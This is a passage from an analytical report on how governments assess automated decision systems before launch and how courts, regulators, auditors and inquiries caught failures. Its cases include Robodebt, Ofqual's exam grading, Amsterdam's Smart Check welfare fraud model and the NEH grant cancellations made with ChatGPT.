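Several governments have created or revised assessment duties since most of the failed systems went live, sometimes in response to these cases. The table shows the main duties as of late 2026. The Australian row describes what the Royal Commission proposed.

| Duty | Who assesses | What they must test | Independent check | Publication | Can a bad result stop the launch? |
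|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: fundamental rights impact assessment | The public body using the system | No set test | None before launch | Summary in an EU database, with exceptions such as policing | Not automatically |
| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department | Data, for bias | Expert review above the lowest risk level | Yes, before launch | Ministers must approve the riskiest systems |
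| US: 2025 budget office rules | The federal agency | Performance under realistic conditions | A reviewer inside the agency | List of uses and summaries of waivers | An official may accept the risk |
| UK: DPIA and equality duty | The public body | No set test, but reasonable inquiries into bias | The regulator, if high risks remain | Not required | The regulator can intervene |
| Australia: Royal Commission proposals | The department proposing the policy | No set test | A possible audit body | Rules and algorithms open to experts | Not automatically |

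### What the duties require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who gets public benefits, evaluating students and recognising faces in public. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a public body must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. It must describe how it will use the system, which groups this will probably affect, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to a regulator but does not have to wait for approval.

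Nothing on that list requires the public body to measure an error rate. The AI Act puts the duties on accuracy and bias mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. Providers of most high-risk systems used by public bodies check their own compliance.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs.

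Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a benefits model on 1 December 2027, the day before the new date, could therefore wait 32 months to comply. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems generally. But that date comes from a paragraph about older systems, so a new system launched in 2028 should have to comply from the start.

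The July amendment also allows public bodies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data will do. This could have helped in South Wales, where police did not know the ethnicity of everyone their cameras had scanned. However, the amendment states that this permission does not oblige the body using the system to look for bias.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, including those that follow fixed rules. Departments fill in a questionnaire that awards points for risk and for safeguards. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the risk score falls by 15%, so a system that scored 55% would drop from the third level to the second.

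That score reflects how much is at stake rather than how often the system is wrong, so a program that makes mistakes in most cases can still get a low score if each decision is minor and easy to reverse. The directive separately requires departments to test their data for bias and to consult their lawyers from the concept stage.

The American rules come closer to requiring a realistic accuracy test. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice. If a supplier withholds its code or data, the agency must find another way to test the system. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the memorandum's minimum requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not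 have covered the systems in Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas, which state agencies ran.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the DPIA but relaxed the restriction on fully automated decisions. Organisations can now generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to the use of sensitive data. These safeguards mostly help after a decision has gone wrong. The public sector equality duty still applies, including the duty to make reasonable inquiries, which the Court of Appeal described in *Bridges*.

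In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concentrated on what ministers see before they approve a policy. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies or Cabinet ministers. The Commission also asked the government to consider creating a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to audit them for technical faults, bias and ease of use.

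In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and promised to develop the legal framework. Accepting a recommendation in principle left the government free to pursue the same aim by other means or consider the matter further. It refused to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents.

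### Robodebt under today's duties

The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because it applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, as well as very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed rule. The guidelines are not binding, but a court seems unlikely to treat averaging as AI.

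A DPIA can be required whether or not the software counts as AI. If the GDPR had applied, Human Services would have needed one because it was automatically evaluating people's finances to make decisions with legal effects. Canada's directive would also have covered the scheme. Either assessment would have required the department to write down the risks of averaging, but it already had evidence that averaging was inaccurate. The Canadian duty to publish would have helped more, since a casual worker or a welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem from a plain description of the method.

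Today's assessment duties might not have revealed the legal advice of 2014. Article 27's list does not include whether the public body has the legal power to do what it plans. A Canadian department must consult its own lawyers, but in Australia the damaging advice came from lawyers in another department.

If the Royal Commission's recommendation had been in force in March 2015, it would have required the proposal sent to Cabinet to include the advice from Social Services. Leaving the advice out would have broken a clear rule, whereas the existing checklist was ambiguous. Officials at Social Services who knew about the advice could have pointed to that rule when they saw the proposal without it.

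Officials could still have found a way around the rule. Human Services had removed averaging from the proposal, so it could have argued that the advice was about an earlier plan. A department can also avoid attaching advice by not asking for any. The Commission wanted proposals to state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, agreed with the advice, but this would apply only if advice existed.

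Another recommendation covers the unfinished advice that Social Services received in 2018. Departments would have three months to have draft advice finalised or to record why they had decided against it. Officials could still make a bad decision, as long as they recorded their reasons.

### The exam model under today's duties

Ofqual's grading model is more likely to count as AI, because it used past data to predict results. But it mainly carried forward each school's earlier results, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule. The guidelines also exclude some uses of regression, the method behind Austria's jobseeker scores.

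In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to this part of the guidelines, arguing that logistic regression falls within the Act when officials use it to decide who is eligible for benefits. This reading is sensible because the Act is supposed to protect people from harmful decisions, and an old statistical method can harm them as much as a new one.

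If the Act had applied to Ofqual, Article 27 would have required it to assess risks to "categories of natural persons and groups". Ofqual had already studied fairness by group. The assessment could have reported the small differences between groups that Ofqual found without showing how many pupils would get the wrong grade. The provider's duty to achieve appropriate accuracy is more relevant to wrong grades, but Ofqual had also measured accuracy for individuals, using rankings taken from real exam marks.

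The American requirement for realistic testing might have exposed the problem with those perfect rankings. Ofqual could have rerun the model many times, adding different plausible mistakes to the rankings each time, to better estimate the errors in individual grades.

Even that estimate would not have been enough to decide whether to use the model, since relying on teachers' grades would have been unfair too. The most useful result of an assessment might have been a proper appeal process, prepared before August. Britain's 2025 safeguards could now give pupils a right to contest a fully automated grade, but Ofqual denied that its grades were fully automated, and a court might have to decide whether they were.

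### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model far more thoroughly than most governments in the earlier cases had tested their systems, and then abandoned it. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decided which benefit applications needed investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

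The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims, to give each application a risk score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. Applications scoring above 0.56 would go to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the person's home.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Feedback from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to use fewer variables. But in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

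The city then tried the model on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

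Whether a model is fair can depend on which errors one counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of everyone wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
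| Share of people not needing investigation who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the second. The city chose to equalise the third because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

That choice is reasonable, but it gives innocent people in the two groups different chances of being flagged. About 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data, and 40% of the others, did not need investigating (the third row divided by the fourth). If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 53), and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance (15 ÷ 40.3). The two groups' real behaviour may have differed less than these figures indicate, because the data relied on investigators' subjective judgements.

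To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases from non-Western applicants less weight if they had deserved investigation and more if they had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In a new test, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

### What the live pilot found

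From June to August 2023 the city used Smart Check on all new applications, and an employee checked each result, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It mainly increased the number of investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find a problem than before.

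Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The table's figures for Dutch applicants imply that the original model caught about 44% of the applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. At those rates, about 37% of the people it flags are innocent if half of all applications deserve investigation, and about 89% are innocent if only 7% do.

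A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained. Some of it may have been chance, since three months of applications provide less evidence than the 11 months used in the earlier test. The pilot also had no comparison group, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers. The city could have assigned applications at random to the model or a caseworker and compared the results.

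In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. By then the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros.

Amsterdam's assessment mattered because officials were prepared to act on a bad result. The developers knew they would lose the project if they could not correct the bias, and the city had said in advance that it wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found problems. The expected savings were also tiny compared with Robodebt's, which probably made the model easier to cancel. Mounting political pressure also contributed, and the city had given journalists its code and documents before the pilot, which would have made poor results hard to hide.

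The approvals on paper had not shown how the model would behave in use. The Participation Council was right to be worried, and following its advice would have spared the people the model wrongly flagged during the pilot. But rejecting Smart Check did not end wrongful investigations, because the caseworkers it was meant to replace were also biased.

### The case against heavier duties

Cost is a serious objection. The European Union justified its 2026 amendments to the AI Act partly by finding that compliance was more burdensome than expected. Amsterdam paid for years of work and got no usable system. However, the city had expected to save €2.4 million a year, so a successful model would probably have repaid its development cost within a year. Robodebt cost the Australian government far more than it saved. These cases support expensive testing for systems that can take money or essential care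 from many people, though they don't prove that every system needs it.

Longer forms may also add paperwork without improving the evidence. The EU now lets public bodies copy relevant parts of a DPIA into the new rights assessment, and its AI Office must develop a questionnaire to simplify the work. This avoids duplication, but an agency could also copy over a weak analysis. Requiring a few measured results, such as the share of flagged people who are innocent, would be more useful than adding questions about how officials intend to manage risk.

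Delaying a good system can also do harm if it would have helped people sooner or made fewer mistakes than staff. The fairest comparison is with the process the system would replace, which is why Amsterdam's test of its caseworkers was valuable. A department can run such a test alongside its existing process without letting the software affect anyone. It can then introduce the system gradually and keep a comparison group.

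Some critics doubt that any test before launch can rule out discrimination. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. Amsterdam's pilot supports her point, since the corrected model had looked much fairer in the earlier test. Agencies therefore have good reason to keep measuring errors after launch and to decide beforehand what result would make them stop. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, went further and thought Smart Check had fundamental problems that nobody could fix. If he is right, a better assessment could do harm by making an unacceptable use of software look respectable.

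Duties that apply only to AI can also encourage agencies to choose a worse method. A fixed rule like Robodebt's needs no assessment under Article 27, while a more accurate machine learning model for the same task might need one. Canada avoids this by covering automated decisions whatever technique they use. The drawback is that officials have to assess many simple, harmless programs.

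## How well courts work as a backstop

A court can catch what earlier checks missed only if people learn that an automated system affected them and have the right and the means to sue. They also need enough evidence to prove their case and a ruling that comes in time to help them. The court then needs the power to order a useful remedy, and the government has to obey. The challenges met these conditions unevenly.

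### Learning about the system and getting to court

Systems that take money are the easiest to notice, because people eventually get a demand or lose a tax refund. The cause may still be unclear. Claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, saw their payments swing from month to month, but staff had not warned them that this could depend on the day they applied. Systems that only score or flag people are much harder to detect. Edward Bridges knew about the cameras in Cardiff because he walked past the police van. The two writers who challenged SyRI could not connect it to anything in their own lives.

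Most people who sued had support from an organisation. Liberty backed Bridges, Victoria Legal Aid represented Deanna Amato, and Legal Aid of Arkansas brought the cases over home care. Whether a court ever reviews a system therefore depends heavily on which cases these groups have the staff to take.

How well courts work as a backstop also depends on who may sue and by when. SyRI might never have been challenged in court if Dutch law had not let organisations sue on the public's behalf. In Michigan, a six-month deadline prevented many people who had lost money from suing.

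### What access to evidence is worth

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tried to measure how much evidence matters in 168 disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025, most of them American, in areas including jobs, housing, policing and government benefits. Stewart classed challengers as having full access if they obtained the input data, the results, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue what different inputs would have produced. Challengers had partial access if they saw only results or could infer a pattern from overall figures. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

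| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access concerned online platforms, which American law specially protects from liability. Explanations were a poor substitute for evidence, as challengers lost all four finished cases in which they received a detailed explanation of the decision but no evidence to check it against.

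These figures need caution because one person did all the coding and the published list of cases does not match the results. The list has 38 cases without access, ten more than the table. Fourteen of those 38 had finished, and one of the 14 had succeeded, a success rate of 7%.

Several entries for government systems are also wrong or doubtful. Stewart records full access for SyRI, but the Dutch judges never saw the risk model and refused to order its release. Stewart counts Austria's jobseeker model as a success for its critics because of the 2020 ban, but a court overturned the ban within months. Stewart also counts the A-level algorithm as a success with full access. The access rating is easier to defend because Ofqual published so much, but no court ruled on the algorithm. Moving only SyRI to the group without access would raise that group's success rate to 2 in 15, or 13%.

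The gap between the groups would still be very wide, but part of it may come from how Stewart defined access. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. Well-argued cases were therefore more likely to be counted as having access to evidence.

The correlation also cannot show that more people would win if they got the evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. Suppose lawyers take 20 strong complaints, obtain the evidence and win 18. Ten people with weaker complaints sue on their own, get no evidence and lose. Claimants with evidence won 90% of their cases and those without it won none, but the ten might have lost even with the evidence.

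Claimants can also choose a legal argument that needs less evidence, as they did in the SyRI, South Wales and Arkansas cases. But rulings on such arguments reveal little about how often a system was wrong.

Stewart proposes letting people test a system before they sue. Someone who received an adverse decision could change the details entered up to 50 times and see whether the result changed. This could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt quickly. A casual worker could have moved the same yearly pay from one fortnight to another, seen that the debt stayed the same, and realised that the calculation didn't depend on when she had earned the money. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow such tests only through licensed representatives, so that cheats could not learn how to avoid suspicion.

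### How long it took

The table shows the time from each system's launch to the first important ruling or withdrawal. The last column shows the time until compensation was approved, rather than paid, because payment can take longer.

| System | Launch | First decisive ruling or withdrawal | Time taken | Time from launch to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Government ended averaging, November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 11 months; almost 11 years for the second settlement |
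| SyRI | January 2014, under its own law | Judgment, February 2020 | 6 years 1 month | None awarded |
| South Wales facial recognition | May 2017 | Appeal judgment, August 2020 | 3 years 3 months | None awarded |
| A-level algorithm | 13 August 2020 | Withdrawal, 17 August 2020 | 4 days | None awarded |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Agency ended automatic fraud findings, August 2015 | 1 year 10 months | 10 years 3 months |
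| Idaho budget tool | July 2011 | Judgment, 2016 | About 5 years | None found |
| Arkansas care formula | January 2016 | Statewide ban, May 2018 | 2 years 4 months | None found for this formula |
| BOSCO | November 2017 | Order to disclose the code, September 2025 | 7 years 10 months | None awarded |
| AMAS | Trial from autumn 2018 | Regulator's ban, August 2020 | About 2 years | None; a court cleared it in 2025 |

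Excluding AMAS, which was never used nationwide, the median wait was a little under four years. Delay was expensive for the people affected. The Australian government recovered an average of about A$14 million a month over Robodebt's 52 months.

The delays came at different stages. Nobody asked a court to review a Robodebt until February 2019, when 43 of the 52 months had passed. The government stopped using averaging less than ten months later, so faster judges would have made little difference. In Michigan, Grant Bauserman sued within two years of the launch, but his lawsuit lasted more than eight years. Civio asked for BOSCO's code ten months after the program went live and spent seven years pursuing it.

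Temporary orders can protect people during a case, but the one in Arkansas covered only the seven plaintiffs, not the thousands of others who had lost hours.

### Grants cut with the help of ChatGPT

A recent American case moved faster. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and writing, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then led by Elon Musk, had looked for projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. They admitted in pretrial questioning that they had used ChatGPT in the search, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

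Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government 13 months later, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). She ruled without a trial because emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony had already established the main facts. She held that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and the right to equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The law gave DOGE no part in NEH grant decisions, which the chair normally makes after review by outside reviewers, agency staff and an advisory council.

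The government argued that one DOGE employee had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of grant descriptions and help explain the decisions. In a passage quoted by the SDNY Blog, McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it excused nothing. The Miami Herald reports that she also criticised staff's instructions to ChatGPT as ill-defined and lacking context. Better instructions would not have saved the cancellations, because DOGE had no power to order them.

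The remedy covered everyone affected. McMahon certified a class of grant recipients, permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to rescind the notices, according to *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The grant recipients had received materially identical notices within three days of one another, whereas Michigan's claimants had failed to get a class action in *Cahoo* partly because their cases differed so much.

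Even a ruling within 13 months came too late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant to spend a year on a book about a temple theft. The grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling on 7 May.

### Two pay packets in one month

English judges often choose a much weaker remedy, a declaration, as the Court of Appeal did in a case about Universal Credit.

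The benefit depends on what a person earns in each monthly assessment period. When payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many employers pay early. For people whose assessment periods ended around payday, the software could then count two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

Having two paydays in one monthly period cost some claimants money, because they could earn only a certain amount each period before losing any benefit. At April 2020 rates, a single parent receiving help with housing costs could earn £292 and then lost 63p of benefit for each further pound. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month. With one payday in each period, she would lose 0.63 × (£472 − £292) = £113.40 a month, or £226.80 over two months. With both paydays in one period, she would lose 0.63 × (£944 − £292) = £410.76. The extra loss of £183.96 could recur several times a year.

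In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), Lady Justice Rose found the minister's refusal to solve the problem irrational, a ground on which claimants rarely win. The problem was predictable and might affect 85,000 people. It also worked against Universal Credit's aim of making work pay. One of the four claimants, Claire Woods, had turned down a promotion because of it.

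The department's main defence was that its automated system could not easily handle an exception. The software had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018. One official said that changing how it handled assessment periods would require a complete rebuild costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million. Rose did not believe that programmers were unable to make the software recognise a payday that had moved. The judges found nothing in the evidence to show that every solution would be unacceptably expensive, though they did not hold that cost was irrelevant.

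The lawsuit also revealed a gap in the planning. At a workshop in January 2012, officials estimated that weekends and bank holidays would shift the dates of 30 million benefit payments a year, and planned for this. But Rose found no sign in the planning documents that anyone had told the minister employers would move wages for the same reason.

The court left the solution to the minister and set no deadline. The department pointed this out in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, though it said it was working on a solution. It described the people affected as a small minority. That was fair as a proportion, since 85,000 is about 1.3% of the 6.5 million households the government expected to be eligible, but it is still a large number of people to leave waiting.

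Three years later, in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal set aside as unlawful four decisions about one claimant's benefit. The department had made two of them in August and November 2020, after losing in the Court of Appeal. The declaration therefore helped someone who had not taken part in the original case, but the claimant still had to appeal.

### Whether governments obeyed

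Officials seldom refused outright to obey the courts. More often they acted late, as with BOSCO's code and Idaho's new budget tool, or kept using much the same method, as in the later Dutch neighbourhood projects and Arkansas's emergency rule.

Courts can enforce an order to stop using a system more easily than an order to build a better one. A judge can easily check whether Arkansas is still using a formula. Idaho had to choose a new assessment, get permission to use it, test it and train staff, and each step gave the department a plausible reason for delay. Even the contempt finding had few consequences for the department.

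The scope of a ruling also affects how much compliance achieves. A broader order against SyRI might have prevented the later neighbourhood projects, but the judges had not heard a case about every way agencies share data, and many of those ways may be reasonable.

### How governments avoid a precedent

A government that faces many similar claims has good reason to concede the strong ones. A ruling against income averaging might put at risk about 433,000 times what the government lost, on average, by dropping one person's Robodebt, so even a slim chance of defeat in court made dropping it worthwhile.

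The Australian government tried to avoid a court ruling on Madeleine Masterton's debt, and it avoided other rulings by settling and by not appealing when it lost in tribunals. Pi and colleagues list delay and strategic concession together as one of six ways in which institutions respond to challenges. The others are denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, making it harder to complain, defending the algorithm and avoiding scrutiny.

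Changing the system can have the same effect as settling, as happened with London's old facial recognition policy and Arkansas's appeal over its formula.

An agency that fixes a mistake after someone sues may not be trying to escape a ruling, though. In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked New Zealand's Ministry of Justice for a report of his criminal convictions. Throughout the report, the software had given the date of sentencing as the date of conviction. He couldn't get this corrected through a court registry or the Privacy Commissioner, so he took the government to court without a lawyer. Three days before a hearing in November 2024, the ministry sent him a new report with the column of conviction dates removed.

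The High Court held that it could not review the report because producing it was "essentially mechanical". In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), Justice Cull, writing for the Court of Appeal, disagreed, reasoning that a court could review the software's output because the ministry ran the software and was ultimately responsible for its accuracy. This principle is valuable because a government could otherwise avoid judicial review by automating its decisions. But the court dismissed Yorston's appeal because the ministry had corrected the errors, and it left open how far such a review could go.

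A second kind of report from the same system had also misdated two offences, giving 2006 instead of 2004. Judges rely on these reports every day in sentencing. The Court of Appeal found the errors concerning but could not pursue them, because nobody had prepared arguments about them. The Supreme Court of New Zealand took the same view that July in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026) and refused a further appeal, since Yorston had nothing more to gain from the case. It also saw little chance of overturning the finding that the mistakes were administrative errors, not the deliberate falsification he alleged.

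Yorston got his record corrected, which was what he could reasonably expect from a lawsuit. The rulings do not establish how many other people's reports were wrong or whether the ministry had fixed the underlying fault. A court that decides only the dispute before it can easily miss a mistake that software repeats in thousands of other files.

Group claims make it harder for a government to avoid a court ruling. A government cannot end a class action by cancelling one person's debt, and the Dutch state could not have satisfied the organisations challenging SyRI by deleting one person's file. But a government can still settle with the whole group, as happened in Australia and Michigan, and leave the legal question undecided. Claimants often have good reason to accept, because they need the money and could lose at trial. Publishing tribunal decisions would also help, since later claimants could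 cite them.

### What the lawsuits achieved

Lawsuits were an effective way to get information from governments. Without the Idaho case, outsiders might never have learned that the state had built its budget tool from about a fifth of its records. The grants case produced sworn admissions about ChatGPT, and Johnson's case produced planning documents more than eight years old. Disclosure was sometimes incomplete, as in the Robodebt class action.

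The prospect of losing in court also led governments to change course before any judge had ruled. Australia abandoned income averaging for this reason. Litigation, or the threat of it, was one of several pressures that led England to withdraw its A-level grades and Michigan to end automatic fraud findings.

Lawsuits were much less reliable at compensating people. Among the nine systems in the table, only the Robodebt and MiDAS cases led to large payments for those harmed, both through settlements. Compensation matters less for a face scan than for a false debt, but a family in Arkansas that went without care also suffered a serious loss.

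Some rulings improved later checks. After *Bridges*, London's police could satisfy the judges by drafting a clearer policy. It is harder to tell whether the ruling led other forces to test their software for bias. *Johnson* may have less influence, because Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the decision depended on "its own very particular circumstances".

### Courts compared with other overseers

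Courts were rarely the first to find a problem. The table compares what some of the other overseers found and when.

| Overseer | Finding | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data protection authority | The ministry had not justified SyRI's intrusion on privacy | 2012, more than 7 years before the judgment | The ministry went ahead |
| Michigan's auditor general | The agency was mishandling undelivered mail | July 2015, a month before automatic findings ended | Added to the pressure on the agency |
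| Australia's Ombudsman | Missed Robodebt's illegality | April 2017, more than 2 years before averaging ended | Departments cited the report in their defence |
| Austria's data protection authority | AMAS lacked a sufficient legal basis | August 2020, before the nationwide launch | A ban, which a court overturned |
| Lighthouse Reports and Argos | Dutch agencies were running projects similar to SyRI | 2022, 2 years after the judgment | An external review and later a halt |
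| Robodebt Royal Commission | Officials had concealed legal advice from 2014 | July 2023, more than 3 years after averaging ended | New evidence for a larger settlement |

An auditor can examine a whole agency without waiting for a suitable claimant. Michigan's auditor criticised the agency for leaving phone calls unanswered, which the appeals judges in *Cahoo* did not count against the officials being sued. But the auditor could not award compensation.

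Ombudsmen are cheaper and quicker than courts. Australia's ombudsman published his report about three months after he began investigating, but he relied too heavily on the departments' assurances. A court can also accept a false account from the government, though a claimant's lawyers have a strong reason to challenge it.

Regulators can act earliest if they have the power to stop a system. Austria's regulator had that power and is the only overseer here that blocked a system before full use. The Dutch authority could only advise, so it could not stop SyRI. Giving a regulator the power to stop a system also carries a risk, because Austria's employment service needed five years to establish in court that the ban was wrong.

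Journalists found problems that nobody had yet taken to court, and they could follow a practice after it changed its name. But they had no power to end the Dutch neighbourhood projects, and what they could prove depended on what officials released or insiders told them.

Public inquiries gave by far the best account of why the checks had failed. The Robodebt Royal Commission could trace the 2014 legal advice between departments and question the people who had handled it. Its evidence also opened the way to a second, much larger settlement for the people who had sued. However, inquiries usually come late, and politicians decide whether to hold them.
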